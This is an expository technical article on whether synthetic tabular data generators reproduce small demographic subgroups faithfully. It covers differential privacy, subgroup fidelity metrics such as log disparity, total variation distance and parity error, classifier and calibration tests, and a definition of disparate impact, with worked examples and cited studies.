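# Preserving minority-group statistics in synthetic tabular data

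## Synthetic tables, small groups and privacy noise

Synthetic tabular data are artificial records that a model produces to stand in for real ones. An organisation fits the model, called a synthetic data generator or "generator", to a table with one row per person and one column per attribute, such as age, sex, diagnosis or income. It then draws new rows from the generator and shares them instead of the real rows. Challagundla, Dorodchi and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation*, write the unknown distribution of the real records as P(X). The generator is an estimate of P(X), and each synthetic row is a draw from that estimate.

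Synthetic data originated in official statistics, where Donald Rubin proposed in 1993 that agencies release fully synthetic person-level records drawn from a model of the confidential ones (Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2026, *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*). Hospitals now have a similar motive, since laws such as the EU's GDPR and the US health-privacy act HIPAA restrict what they may share with researchers. Lenders want outside teams to build credit-risk and fraud models without seeing customers' transactions. *Synthetic Tabular Data* (Cormode, Maddock and colleagues, 2025) mentions a national release of live-birth statistics built with PrivBayes, one of the generators described below. Some uses demand little accuracy. A software tester needs rows in a valid format, and the statistics in those rows can be wrong without harm (Jordon, Houssiau and colleagues, 2022,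 *Synthetic Data*), but a researcher who counts patients needs much greater accuracy.

A synthetic table can closely match the overall statistics of the real data and still misrepresent a small group. Suppose a real table has 10,000 people, 9,500 in group A and 500 in group B. In A, 30% (2,850 people) had a positive outcome, such as an approved loan, compared with 10% of B (50 people), which makes the rate 29% overall. If a generator gave everyone in B a negative outcome, the overall rate would fall only to 28.5%, and the error would probably go unnoticed in a check of overall figures. The column that separates A from B is called the sensitive attribute, and the records that share one of its values form a subgroup.

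### Four families of generator

Marginals-based generators work from tables of counts. A marginal counts how often each combination of values occurs in one or a few columns. In the example, the marginal of group by outcome has four cells, holding 2,850, 6,650, 50 and 450 people. *Winning the NIST Contest* (McKenna, Miklau and Sheldon, 2021) describes the general recipe: the generator selects some marginals, measures them (with added noise if privacy requires it), fits a distribution over all the columns that agrees with the measurements as well as possible, and samples rows from it. Generators don't count every combination across all the columns because almost every cell would be empty. In the contest, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran in 2018 with data from the 1940 US census, the practice table had 98 columns and about 661,000 records, against some 5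 × 10^205 possible rows.

The methods in this family differ mostly in how they select marginals. PrivBayes builds a network in which each column depends on a few others. MST scores pairs of columns by mutual information (how much one column reveals about the other) and keeps the tree of pairs with the highest total score. AIM repeatedly picks the marginal with the largest expected gain in accuracy, allowing for the noise, then measures it and refits the model. The choice matters a good deal for B, because the output lacks any dependence that the selected marginals do not capture, directly or through other columns.

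A generative adversarial network, or GAN, has no explicit tables of counts. One neural network turns random numbers into records while a second, the discriminator, learns to tell those records from real ones, and the two train against each other. CTGAN, the best-known version for tables, picks categories during training with a probability based on the logarithm of their frequency, so that rare values come up more often. The characteristic fault of GANs is mode collapse, in which whole regions of the data are missing from the output. Bi and colleagues warn that the missing regions can be those of minority groups, even when the aggregate scores still look good.

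Diffusion models gradually add noise to real records and train a network to remove it. To generate a new record, the trained network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. Tables complicate this because they mix numbers with categories. TabDDPM adds noise to each column separately, using one kind for numerical columns and another for categorical ones. TabSyn first maps each row to a list of continuous values and runs the diffusion on those. Cormode and colleagues report that TabDDPM preserves column statistics far better than CTGAN does, and that TabSyn improves on TabDDPM across many tasks. Nothing in the architecture guarantees that a diffusion model will cover a small subgroup, so this has to be checked case by case.

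Tabular foundation models do most of their training before they are given the real table. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, trained a network called TabPFN on around 100 million artificial datasets, each built from a random causal graph (a diagram with an arrow from each column to the columns it directly influences). The trained network takes an entire new table as context and predicts a missing column without retraining. To generate records, it fills in columns one after another, drawing each value based on those already filled in. Tugnoli, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Improving TabPFN's Synthetic Data Generation by Integrating Causal Structure*, found that the order of the columns affects the result. Suppose two unrelated columns both influence a third, and the third comes first in the table. The network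 then draws the two causes given their common effect, and the causes are related among records that share the same value of that effect. With exact predictions, this relationship would cancel out over the whole table, but small errors leave a correlation that the real data lack. Drawing each column from its direct causes alone improved the output in most of their tests.

TabPFN's supported table size has grown from 1,000 rows in the first version to a million, according to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026). Most work on this family has gone into prediction, and Li, Jiang and Ye (2026), in *TabGift*, describe generation as relatively underexplored. Their hybrid is a pretrained diffusion model that takes a small sample of real rows as context, and they tested it with as few as 16 rows.

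### Differential privacy

Synthetic rows do not guarantee privacy, because a generator can memorise its training records and reproduce them. Unusual people are the hardest to hide. Jordon and colleagues give the example of a multi-billionaire in a table of wealth, where the synthetic statistics on the very rich must either be wrong or expose somebody. Removing names from real records does not guarantee privacy either. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), in *Differential Privacy*, describe how Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, found the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts in an "anonymised" release in 1997. She bought the Cambridge voter rolls for $20. Six people in Cambridge shared the governor's birth date, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his zip code.

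Differential privacy is a guarantee about the procedure that produces an output, whatever an attacker already knows. Let M be a randomised procedure that takes a table and returns something: a count, a fitted model or a whole synthetic table. Call two tables D and D′ neighbours if adding or removing one person's record turns one into the other. M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

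Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger protection and more noise. At ε = 0.3, one person's presence can raise the probability of any output by a factor of at most 1.35. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and at ε = 8 it is nearly 3,000. The NIST contest scored entries at these three settings. Many generators satisfy a slightly weaker version, which adds a tiny term δ to this bound to allow for a small probability of failure.

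The simplest way to meet the definition is the Laplace mechanism. Adding or removing one person changes a count, such as B's 50 positive cases, by at most 1. The mechanism publishes the count plus a random number from the Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. If the true count is c, the probability density of publishing the value z is (ε/2) × exp(−ε|z − c|). For a neighbouring table with true count c + 1, the distance from z to the true count differs by at most 1, so the two densities differ by a factor of at most e^ε, which is what the definition requires. If one person can change a statistic by more than 1, the scale grows in proportion to that change.

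The average size of this noise is 1/ε, regardless of the count. At ε = 0.1 it is 10, which is 20% of B's 50 positive cases but only about 0.35% of A's 2,850. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* list this larger effect on small groups as a hazard. A whole marginal needs no more noise per cell than a single count, because each person is counted in exactly one cell. PrivBayes uses Laplace noise for its counts, according to *The Importance of Being Discrete* (2025), while MST uses normally distributed noise, which requires the version of differential privacy with δ.

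Three rules govern what happens when procedures combine, and most of the later argument about minority groups and privacy depends on them.

- **Sequential composition.** If several private procedures read the same records, their budgets add up. A generator that measures ten marginals with a total budget of 1 can give each of them 0.1, and the Laplace noise in every cell is then ten times larger than if it had measured only one.
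- **Parallel composition.** If the procedures read separate sets of people, the total cost is the largest single budget. Measuring A with ε = 1 and B with ε = 1 costs 1 overall, because adding or removing one person affects only one of the two groups.
- **Post-processing.** Anything computed from a private output, without going back to the real records, costs no further privacy.

The second rule depends on the definition of neighbours. *Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) uses another common definition, under which neighbouring tables have the same size and differ in one person's record. Replacing a member of A with a member of B then changes both groups, so their budgets add. Values of ε from papers that use different definitions are therefore not strictly comparable.

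The third rule makes marginals-based generators practical, because they use privacy budget only to select and measure marginals, not to fit the model or sample from it. The rule also lets anyone who receives a private synthetic table reweight it, correct it or train a model on it without using more budget. A correction that needs B's true rate from the real data does use more.

Privacy usually has to be built into a GAN during training. At each step, the training algorithm limits the influence of any one record and adds noise to the update, which uses up part of the privacy budget. The results have been poor. Cormode and colleagues describe a benchmark of 12 private generators on seven datasets in which most GAN-based methods failed to reproduce even single-column counts, while the marginals-based ones held up on simple statistics and on prediction. In another study they cite, a private version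 of CTGAN did no better with a larger privacy budget, which suggests that noise was not its only problem. The evidence is thinner for wide tables, where one private GAN stayed competitive, and as of their 2025 survey nobody had systematically compared the best marginals-based methods with private diffusion models. Tabular foundation models need privacy protection too. Although TabPFN is pretrained on artificial data, it has to read the real table to generate a synthetic one.

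### Datasets that recur

Most experiments in this field use the same few public tables. The sizes below come from Angelozzi and Arcolezi's benchmark; other papers clean the data differently.

- **Adult** holds 47,621 people from US census data, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, usually with sex as the sensitive attribute.
- **COMPAS** holds 5,050 criminal defendants, and the task is to predict reoffending, with race as the sensitive attribute.
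- **The American Community Survey** is a large US Census Bureau survey from which researchers cut newer versions of the Adult task, often one state at a time (Utah gives 16,337 people).

### Three tables that could each be fair to B

In the earlier example of 10,000 people, the generator's owner wants 10,000 synthetic records that treat group B fairly. We ignore privacy noise for now and assume the generator can produce any table the owner requests. Here are three candidates.

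| Synthetic table | B's share of records | Positive in B | Positive in A | Positive overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 5% | 50 of 500 (10%) | 2,850 of 9,500 (30%) | 29% |
| Enlarged | 50% | 500 of 5,000 (10%) | 1,500 of 5,000 (30%) | 20% |
| Equalised | 5% | 145 of 500 (29%) | 2,755 of 9,500 (29%) | 29% |

The copy is fair in the sense that its statistics, such as how often members of a group get loans, are as accurate for B as for A. The enlarged table keeps both groups' rates but changes how many records each group has, so that a model trains on as many records from B as from A. Its overall rate no longer matches the population's, and its 5,000 records for B are still based on 500 real people. The equalised table removes the link between group and outcome. The demographic parity gap, which is the difference between the two groups' rates of positive outcomes, is 20 percentage points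 in the first two tables and zero in the third. But the equalised table misreports B, showing 145 positive cases where there were 50.

No table can satisfy all three demands. A copy must keep B's share at 5% and its rate at 10%, but enlarging B changes the share and equalising outcomes changes the rate. An owner could do both, making B half the records and equalising rates across groups, but the result would be even further from a copy. More data or a better generator would not help, because the demands conflict even with a perfect generator. A fourth position is that only the part of the 20-point gap that comes from unfair causes should be removed. This may put B's rate between 10% and 29%, depending on which causes one counts as unfair.

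If a marginals-based generator measures the group and outcome columns separately and never measures anything that connects them, it will treat the two as independent and give B a positive rate of about 29%. A deliberate correction would produce the same equalised figures, so a reader who has only the synthetic table cannot tell which of the two happened.

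## How to measure whether a subgroup has been reproduced

All the measures below compare the synthetic table with real records, because group B's figures cannot be checked from the synthetic table alone. B may make up the wrong share of the rows, the statistics within B may be wrong, or a classifier trained on the table may work worse for real members of B than one trained on real data. Passing a check for one of these problems is little evidence against the other two.

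A fourth table, the no-positives table, is useful alongside the copy, the enlarged table and the equalised table. It comes from the faulty generator mentioned earlier, which gives everyone in B a negative outcome and gets everything else right.

### The group's share of the records

Bhanot, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *The Problem of Fairness in Synthetic Healthcare Data*, score a group's share with log disparity, which they adapted from a measure of how well clinical trials recruit different parts of the population. If the group makes up a fraction r of the real records and s of the synthetic ones, then

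log disparity = ln [ (s / (1 − s)) ÷ (r / (1 − r)) ].

A score of 0 means the group's share is right, and a negative score means the group is under-represented. In the enlarged table, B's share rises from 5% to 50% and its odds rise from 1/19 to 1, so the score is ln 19, or 2.94. The other three tables score 0.

Bhanot and colleagues treat a group as adequately represented if its log disparity is within ±ln 0.9 (about ±0.11), and as severely misrepresented if it is beyond ±ln 0.8 (about ±0.22). A fall in B's share from 5% to 4% gives −0.23, which is severe. They also test whether the two proportions differ significantly, correcting for the number of subgroups because when many are tested, a few will look wrong by chance. The test matters for small tables, where chance alone can produce the same log disparity. With 10,000 rows in each table, the fall from 5% to 4% is much larger than chance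 would usually produce (z = 3.4), but with 1,000 rows it could easily be due to chance (z = 1.1).

The group can be any combination of values, including an outcome. Members of B with a positive outcome make up 0.5% of the real records and 1.45% of the equalised table, a log disparity of 1.07. They are absent from the no-positives table, so the logarithm has no finite value there. Bhanot and colleagues flag such cases separately. The same formula can therefore detect some errors inside a group, if someone tests the right combination.

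Bhanot and colleagues audited three published datasets generated by HealthGAN, a GAN for medical records. One was a synthetic version of an extract from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. It severely under-represented Black patients, over-represented White and Asian patients, and included far too few patients who died. Black women aged 66 to 80 who died were among the subgroups it clearly failed to reproduce. These errors are serious because the dataset was meant for studying how race affects death within 30 days, as earlier researchers had done with such an extract.

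### The statistics inside the group

Total variation distance (TVD) can be computed within a group. Write P(x | B) for the fraction of real B records with the value x, and Q(x | B) for the synthetic fraction. Then

TVD for B = ½ × Σ |Q(x | B) − P(x | B)|,

where the sum runs over all values of x. For the outcome column, B's real distribution is 10% positive and 90% negative. The equalised table has 29% and 71%, so the TVD is ½ × (0.19 + 0.19) = 0.19. For A, whose rate moves from 30% to 29%, it is 0.01.

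Comparing single columns does not show whether the relationships between them have been preserved. Suppose B has 250 homeowners and 250 renters, and 40 of its 50 positive cases are homeowners. A generator that assigns 25 positives to each half reproduces both columns with a TVD of 0, but the two-way marginal of home ownership by outcome has a TVD of 0.06. Nearly all the cells in a marginal over every column would be empty, so *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) computes the TVD within each group for every marginal of one, two, three and four columns, and averages the results at each size.

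A TVD of 0.01 can be trivial for a common outcome and a disaster for a rare one. Parity error uses relative errors instead. Rosenblatt, Stoyanovich and Musco (2024), in *A Simple and Practical Method for Reducing the Disparate Impact*, define it for any statistic f, such as a positive rate or a mean. With k groups G₁ to Gₖ, it is

ω × |f(all) − f̃(all)| / |f(all)| + (1/k) × Σ |f(Gᵢ) − f̃(Gᵢ)| / |f(Gᵢ)|,

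where f̃ is the value in the private or synthetic data, and ω sets the weight of the population figure. Their text describes an average over groups while their printed formula has a plain sum. The version here uses the average, because their choice of ω = 1/k then gives the population the same weight as each group, as they intend. In the equalised table, B's rate is wrong by 190% of its true value, A's by 3.3% and the overall rate by nothing, so the parity error is 0.97. The drawback is that a true rate near zero can dominate the score, and a true rate of exactly zero makes it undefined.

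Neither measure distinguishes implausible records from missing ones. Precision and recall for distributions do, in the version that Sajjadi and colleagues introduced in 2018. Precision concerns how much of the synthetic data resembles something real, and recall how much of the real data the generator covers. For a number λ above 0,

precision = Σ min(λP(x), Q(x)) and recall = Σ min(P(x), Q(x)/λ).

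Varying λ traces a curve of the trade-off between precision and recall. At λ = 1 both equal 1 − TVD. The highest precision, at one end of the curve, is the fraction of synthetic records whose values occur in the real data. The highest recall, at the other end, is the fraction of real records whose values occur in the synthetic data. In the no-positives table, B has a highest precision of 1, because the real data contains negative members of B, but a highest recall of only 0.9. The highest recall over the whole table is 0.995. Because whole-table scores can hide a subgroup's loss in this way, Bi and colleagues recommend computing the scores separately for each subgroup. They also note that a generator may cover every cluster in the data and still misrepresent a group that doctors or lawyers have defined by other criteria. When a table has numerical columns, few records match exactly, so an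 analyst has to group similar records first, and the scores depend on how they are grouped.

Here are the four tables side by side. The whole-table TVD is for the marginal of group by outcome.

| Synthetic table | Log disparity of B | TVD within B | Whole-table TVD | Parity error | Highest recall within B | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 20 points |
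| Enlarged | 2.94 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 1 | 20 points |
| Equalised | 0 | 0.19 | 0.019 | 0.97 | 1 | 0 points |
| No positives | 0 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.51 | 0.9 | 30 points |

The last column shows why a small demographic parity gap is not evidence of subgroup fidelity. The table with no gap has the largest error within B. The gap compares two synthetic groups and does not use the real records. Even a gap of the correct size is weak evidence. A generator that gave B a rate of 40% and A a rate of 60% would match the true gap of 20 points but be wrong by 30 points on both groups. The gap also measures only one column of the data, so B's other statistics may still be wrong.

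In the other two datasets audited by Bhanot and colleagues, groups have the correct share of records but poor internal statistics. One contained synthetic sleep records based on the American Time Use Survey. Measured by log disparity, the shares by age and gender were almost all correct, apart from slightly too few women aged 75 and over and too many men aged 25 to 34. Bhanot and colleagues then averaged each group's sleep time by day and compared the real and synthetic series. Their time-series score is the logarithm of the ratio of the group's resemblance to everyone else's, where resemblance is either the correlation between the two series or the share of steps on which both move in the same direction. When resemblance was measured by correlation, people aged 75 and over scored much worse than the young.

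That result needs care because older people slept about the same every day, and the correlation of a nearly flat series depends largely on small fluctuations. The synthetic averages for older people were close to the real ones. The choice of resemblance score also mattered, since the synthetic data for people aged 25 to 34 scored well on correlation but badly on direction. In the third dataset, insurance claims for more than 280,000 children with autism, the synthetic data reproduced trends poorly for Asian children in five of the seven co-occurring conditions, but generally well for White children. All three synthetic datasets came from one GAN, so they show that published tables can have these faults, but not how common the faults are.

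### Classifiers trained on the table

The usual test of usefulness is to train one classifier on synthetic records and another on real ones, and try both on real people whom neither has seen. For a subgroup, the test set contains only its members:

loss of AUC for B = AUC in B after training on real data − AUC in B after training on synthetic data.

With only the group and outcome columns, a classifier must give every member of B the same score, so its AUC within B is 0.5 for all four tables and the loss is zero. The test needs another column, so this example uses home ownership again. In the real data, 16% of B's homeowners and 4% of its renters have a positive outcome. A classifier that ranks homeowners higher has an AUC of 0.667 within B (counting ties as half). If B's owners and renters have the same positive rate in the synthetic table, the classifier learns no difference between them,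 its AUC falls to 0.5 and the loss is 0.167.

Now suppose the equalised table raises both rates in proportion, to about 46% and 12%. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, which is unchanged, so the loss of AUC is zero even though the classifier would overstate everyone's chances almost threefold. Where the size of a predicted risk matters, as in medicine and lending, evaluators also have to check calibration, meaning whether the predicted risks match the observed frequencies.

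Fidelity and usefulness can point to different victims. Andrey and colleagues took about 490,000 Black and White respondents to the American Community Survey from the five most populous states, generated synthetic versions, and trained classifiers to predict income. These are their results for MST without privacy noise, averaged over ten random splits:

| Group | Average two-way TVD | Loss of AUC |
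|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.076 | 0.079 |
| White women | 0.069 | 0.104 |
| Black men | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Black women | 0.164 | 0.099 |

The generator's error measured by TVD is more than twice as large for Black people as for White people, whereas the loss of AUC is larger for women than for men and differs little by race. Both results can be right, because a column unrelated to income can be badly wrong for Black respondents without affecting an income classifier. That error would still mislead anyone who used the table to describe Black respondents. An equal loss of AUC also does not imply equal accuracy, because the classifier trained on real data may already have been worse for one group.

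*Synthetic but Not Realistic* (Kuo, Gallego and Jorm, 2026) found a similar problem with calibration. The audit fitted two GANs, a diffusion model and a model that fills in masked values to a simulated cohort of 50,000 adults, built from Australian health statistics. All four generators reproduced the overall distribution of each column, but their errors in categorical columns such as diabetes were larger within fifths of the population ranked by neighbourhood disadvantage.

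Kuo and colleagues then trained a model of five-year cardiovascular risk on each synthetic table and measured how far the slope of its calibration curve was from the ideal value of 1. For the simpler GAN, the deviation was 0.048 over the whole cohort, slightly better than the 0.065 for a model trained on the original data. Within the five disadvantage groups, however, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.35, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 for the original-data model. The diffusion model's deviations ranged from 0.22 to 0.80. The smallest of these groups had about 8,000 people, so small sample size alone does not explain the deviations. A good overall calibration score can therefore coexist with poor calibration in every group, although one simulated cohort cannot establish how often this happens with real records.

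### How whole-table scores hide a failure

Two kinds of averaging make B's errors look small. The first is averaging over people. If a generator gets the groups' shares right, the TVD of any marginal that includes the group column is the average of the within-group TVDs, weighted by group size. B's weight is 5%, so its error of 0.10 in the no-positives table adds only 0.005 to the TVD. For a marginal without the group column, errors in A and B can cancel completely, as they do for the overall positive rate in the equalised table.

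The second is over marginals. Platzer and Reutterer (2021), in *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data*, proposed averaging the TVD over all marginals of a given size, after cutting numerical columns into ranges and merging rare categories. Their version of Adult has 15 columns, which give 105 pairs and 455 triples. An error of 0.1 in one pair raises the two-way average by 0.1/105, or less than 0.001. The two effects multiply, so if the equalised table were part of Adult and the other 104 pairs were perfect, B's threefold error in its positive rate would add about 0.0002 (0.019/105) to the score.

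*Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families* (2026) reports two-way averages on Adult of 0.047 for MST and 0.057 for TabPFN, where lower is better. Yet classifiers trained on MST's output reached an AUC of only 0.742, against 0.846 for TabPFN and 0.839 for PrivBayes. The relationships that a predictor needs are apparently a small part of the average, and a minority group's relationships are an even smaller part. Merging rare categories before scoring makes this problem worse if the rare category is itself a small ethnic group.

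Ranking generators by their whole-table scores might still be safe if the ranking were the same in every group. In *Generating Synthetic Electronic Health Record Data*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) ranked seven generators and two simple baselines on MIMIC-III, and compared the rankings for the full dataset with those for six subgroups: women, men, White patients, non-White patients, and patients above and below 50. Most rank correlations were above 0.9. The main exception was an error score that divides each diagnosis's error by its true frequency. On that score, the ranking for patients over 50 had a correlation of only 0.27 with the full-dataset ranking. Some diagnoses are very rare in that group (one code appears in 12.3% of all patients but under 0.1% of those over 50), and dividing by a tiny frequency makes the score erratic.

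The stable ranking of generators across subgroups is weaker evidence than it seems. The synthetic records contained diagnosis codes but no age, sex or race, so Chen and colleagues had to compare the whole synthetic table with each real subgroup. This comparison can test whether a table of all patients happens to describe women or non-White patients, but not whether a generator reproduces them as a group. The ranking could also stay the same if every generator did worse for a minority, and CorGAN, which had the best fidelity of the seven, did score lower in most of the subgroups.

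### The floor set by sample size

Even a perfect generator would show some difference between B's synthetic and real rates, because B's real records are themselves a sample. A rate p estimated from n records has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For B's rate of 10%, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points with 500 records and 4.2 points with 50. With 50 records, a synthetic rate of 14% would be well within the range a second real sample might give.

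The floor rises with the number of cells. For a marginal with 20 equally common cells, the average TVD between two independent samples of real people from the same group is about 0.025 when each sample has 9,500 people, 0.11 when each has 500 and 0.35 when each has 50. Someone who compared raw scores for A and B would conclude that the generator had reproduced B more than four times worse, even though both groups consisted entirely of real people.

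Platzer and Reutterer address this by setting aside part of the real data before fitting the generator. They compute the distance from the training records to the synthetic records and to the held-out ones. The second distance is the score that fresh real data would get. For a subgroup, the held-out records must come from that subgroup, and the synthetic sample should be the same size as the held-out set, because a larger sample would be less noisy. Holding out data is a serious drawback for small groups, since setting aside half of B leaves only 250 of its members for training the generator.

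A synthetic group that is much closer to the training records than the held-out group is also a bad sign, because it suggests the generator has memorised people. Platzer and Reutterer found this with Synthpop, which had one of the two best fidelity scores among the seven generators they tested. Bi and colleagues cite evidence that such overfitting is more common in under-represented groups, so an unusually good score for B is a reason to check privacy.

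Results also vary by chance from one run of the generator to the next. On Adult and COMPAS, *Portable Causal Fairness* found that changing the random seed moved the results about as much as the fairness corrections did, so each corrected run had to be compared with an uncorrected run using the same seed. Picking the best of several runs adds bias. *AuditLock* (2026), a procedure for checking synthetic tables before release, accepts a table only if an upper bound on its loss of usefulness is below a limit fixed in advance. Of 24 candidate tables, 13 would have passed on the estimate alone, but only 6 passed on the bound. These tests used whole datasets, and the uncertainty for a group of 500 people would be greater.

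### Confidence intervals from synthetic records

If a researcher computes a confidence interval from a synthetic table as if its rows were real people, the interval will be too narrow. It accounts for the random draw of m synthetic records from the generator, but not for the earlier draw of n real people from the population. For a simple average with variance σ² per record, drawing the synthetic records adds σ²/m to the variance of the estimate, and drawing the real people adds σ²/n. The total is (σ²/m) × (1 + m/n), so the correct standard error is the usual one multiplied by √(1 + m/n).

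The enlarged table has 5,000 synthetic records for B, based on 500 real ones. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of 9.2% to 10.8% for B's positive rate. The corrected interval is 7.2% to 12.8%, slightly wider than the 7.4% to 12.6% from the 500 real records. The extra rows add no information about B, but they make an uncorrected analysis look more than three times as precise as it is.

Even the corrected interval can be far too narrow. *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal* (Decruyenaere and colleagues, 2023) treated 45,222 people in the Adult dataset as the population, repeatedly drew samples of 5,000, and made a synthetic table of the same size from each. For mean age, uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true value 83.5% of the time with Synthpop, a statistical generator, and 12.2% of the time with CTGAN. The correction raised this to 95% for Synthpop but only 13.2% for CTGAN.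 For the effect of age on income, a relationship between columns, even Synthpop's corrected intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time.

The correction assumes that errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n as the real data grow. In simulations by Decruyenaere and colleagues, errors from neural generators shrank more slowly, so the usual standard error became a larger underestimate with more data. For mean age with CTGAN, it was 46% too small with 50 records and 79% too small with 5,000. The usual formula also leaves out the error from privacy noise. *Noise-Aware Statistical Inference with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2022) proposes intervals that account for it. Such methods exist only for some cases. According to *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026), the procedures with validity guarantees for datasets that mix real and synthetic values cover a limited set of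 statistics, and most of them fill gaps in real records rather than add fully synthetic ones. A data owner can at least publish the number of real people behind each subgroup, which outsiders need to apply even the minimal correction.

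## The case for reproducing every group equally well

An organisation that releases a synthetic table invites people to use it as they would use the real one. On one view, fairness requires only that the table serve this purpose equally well for every group. Andrey and colleagues give the fullest statement of this view. They take the real data as sound, keep the usual aim of estimating the distribution behind those data, and ask whether every group loses the same amount when synthetic records replace real ones. They say that earlier work on fair generators instead treats the real data as biased and trains the generator to produce a different distribution. Bhanot and colleagues had argued for something close to this view in 2021, under the name "fairness of resemblance".

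A generator that reproduced the real distribution exactly would be fair in this sense, at least on average over its random draws. Unfairness is therefore a kind of inaccuracy, and a better generator can reduce it.

### A definition of disparate impact

Let D be the real table, D̃ the synthetic one, and D′ₖ a set of real test records from group k. Let f be whatever the user does with a table, such as training a classifier, and let u score the result on real people. Write

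Δₖ = u(f(D̃), D′ₖ) − u(f(D), D′ₖ)

for the change in group k's score when the user works with the synthetic table instead of the real one. For a chosen f, u and tolerance τ, Andrey and colleagues say that a generator has no disparate impact if |Δₖ − Δₛ| ≤ τ for every pair of groups k and s. In words, switching to synthetic data may hurt everyone, but it must hurt every group by nearly the same amount.

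If f trains a classifier and u is its AUC, then Δₖ is the negative of the AUC loss. In the census data, the losses for MST without noise differed by up to 0.025 between groups, so it passes with τ = 0.03 and fails with τ = 0.02. If f leaves the table unchanged and u is the TVD within the group, the term for the real table is the distance between two sets of real records from that group. This is the sampling floor described earlier, so the definition makes some allowance for small groups. The allowance disappears if the evaluator reuses the training table as the test set, because the distance from a table to itself is zero.

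The definition limits only the differences between the groups' losses, so a generator that ruins every group's statistics to the same degree still satisfies the definition. It can also miss errors in the groups' shares. When loss is measured by within-group TVD, the difference between the groups is 0.10 for the no-positives table and 0.18 for the equalised table, but 0 for both the enlarged table and the copy. Andrey and colleagues consider shares easy to fix, since the owner of a generator that models the group column can draw as many records from each group as they want.

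The choice of u can decide which group appears to lose. *Assessment of differentially private synthetic data for utility and fairness* (2024) compares income classifiers trained on private synthetic versions of Adult (ε = 5). Training on MST's output instead of the real data lowered accuracy by 1.0 percentage point for the minority group and 4.8 points for the privileged group. With PrivBayes, accuracy fell by 3.2 and 9.5 points. The minority's smaller losses may not mean that these generators favour it, because a classifier can score well on a group with few high earners by predicting a low income for everyone. Classifiers trained on the output of two private GANs seem to have done this. Both scored 89.2% for the minority and 69.5% for the privileged group, which is 3.2 and 10.9 points below the accuracy from training on real data.

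### Where unequal error comes from

Andrey and colleagues divide a generator's errors into approximation errors and estimation errors. An approximation error arises when the generator cannot represent the true distribution, however much data it has. An estimation error arises when the generator could represent the distribution but fails to learn it because of too few records, a poor search or privacy noise.

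Home ownership shows how an approximation error can be concentrated in a small group. In B, as before, 16% of the 250 homeowners and 4% of the 250 renters have a positive outcome. Suppose A has 4,750 of each, with rates of 24% for homeowners and 36% for renters, so renters have the higher rate in A. If a generator measures home ownership by outcome only for both groups combined, and measures nothing that links outcome to group, it will give both groups the pooled rates of 23.6% for homeowners and 34.4% for renters. The TVD for this marginal is then 0.01 in A and 0.19 in B.

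The generator has in effect moved 95 positive outcomes from A to B. Because the pooled table is exactly right, any positive outcomes missing from A must appear in B. Those 95 people are 1% of A but 19% of B. The same arithmetic applies whenever a generator gets the pooled counts and the groups' shares right but misses a difference between the groups.

The two groups in this example have equally complex distributions, but Andrey and colleagues are more concerned with groups that differ in complexity. Many marginals-based generators describe a table as a network with arrows between columns, and the researchers measure complexity by the largest number of incoming arrows that any column needs. If B's outcomes depend jointly on age and home ownership, while A's depend only on home ownership, a generator that allows at most one arrow into each column can fit A but not B.

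Estimates are less accurate for groups with fewer or more varied records. When a rate is the same in both groups, B's standard error is 4.4 times A's, because A has 19 times as many people. The search for a structure can add to the error. Many generators choose dependencies one at a time, taking whichever scores best on the whole table, and this greedy search has no strong guarantee of finding the right set. A pattern that exists only in B barely affects the score, so the generator may end up with a structure that suits A. Privacy noise blurs small counts and can also disturb the search. Andrey and colleagues argue that there is no general way to predict whether the noise will widen or narrow the gap between groups.

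### An experiment with known distributions

To separate these causes, Andrey and colleagues generated artificial data from distributions they had designed. Each table had six binary columns, including one for the group, linked by a fixed directed network. They drew 10 sets of random probabilities for this network and adapted each set to four settings.

| Setting | Group 1's share | Most arrows into one column, group 0 | Most arrows into one column, group 1 |
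|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| Fewer samples | 10% | 2 | 2 |
| Higher complexity | 50% | 2 | 3 |
| Double disadvantage | 10% | 2 | 3 |

Even in the base setting, group 1's network had one more arrow than group 0's. The researchers sampled 40,000 records from each distribution, so a 10% minority had about 4,000. They fitted each generator, computed the TVD over all the columns within each group, and subtracted group 0's from group 1's. A positive difference means that the generator reproduced group 1 less accurately.

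The main comparison used MST, AIM and GreedyBayes without privacy noise, and PrivBayes with very little noise (ε = 100). GreedyBayes is a non-private relative of PrivBayes that limits each column to depending directly on at most a fixed number of other columns, set at 2, 3 or 4. MST's tree is too simple for all four settings.

When group 1 was a 10% minority, every generator reproduced it less accurately than the majority. This was true even of PrivBayes, whose output was nearly perfect and whose TVDs for the two groups never differed by more than 0.01. When the groups were the same size, either one could have the higher TVD, depending on the random probabilities.

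Part of the minority's disadvantage may come from the scoring. Andrey and colleagues compared the synthetic records with the training records rather than the known distribution, so their scores aren't adjusted for sample size. If the 32 possible combinations of the other five columns were equally common, a generator that had learned the true distribution perfectly would still have an average TVD of about 0.035 when scored against 4,000 training records and 0.012 when scored against 36,000.

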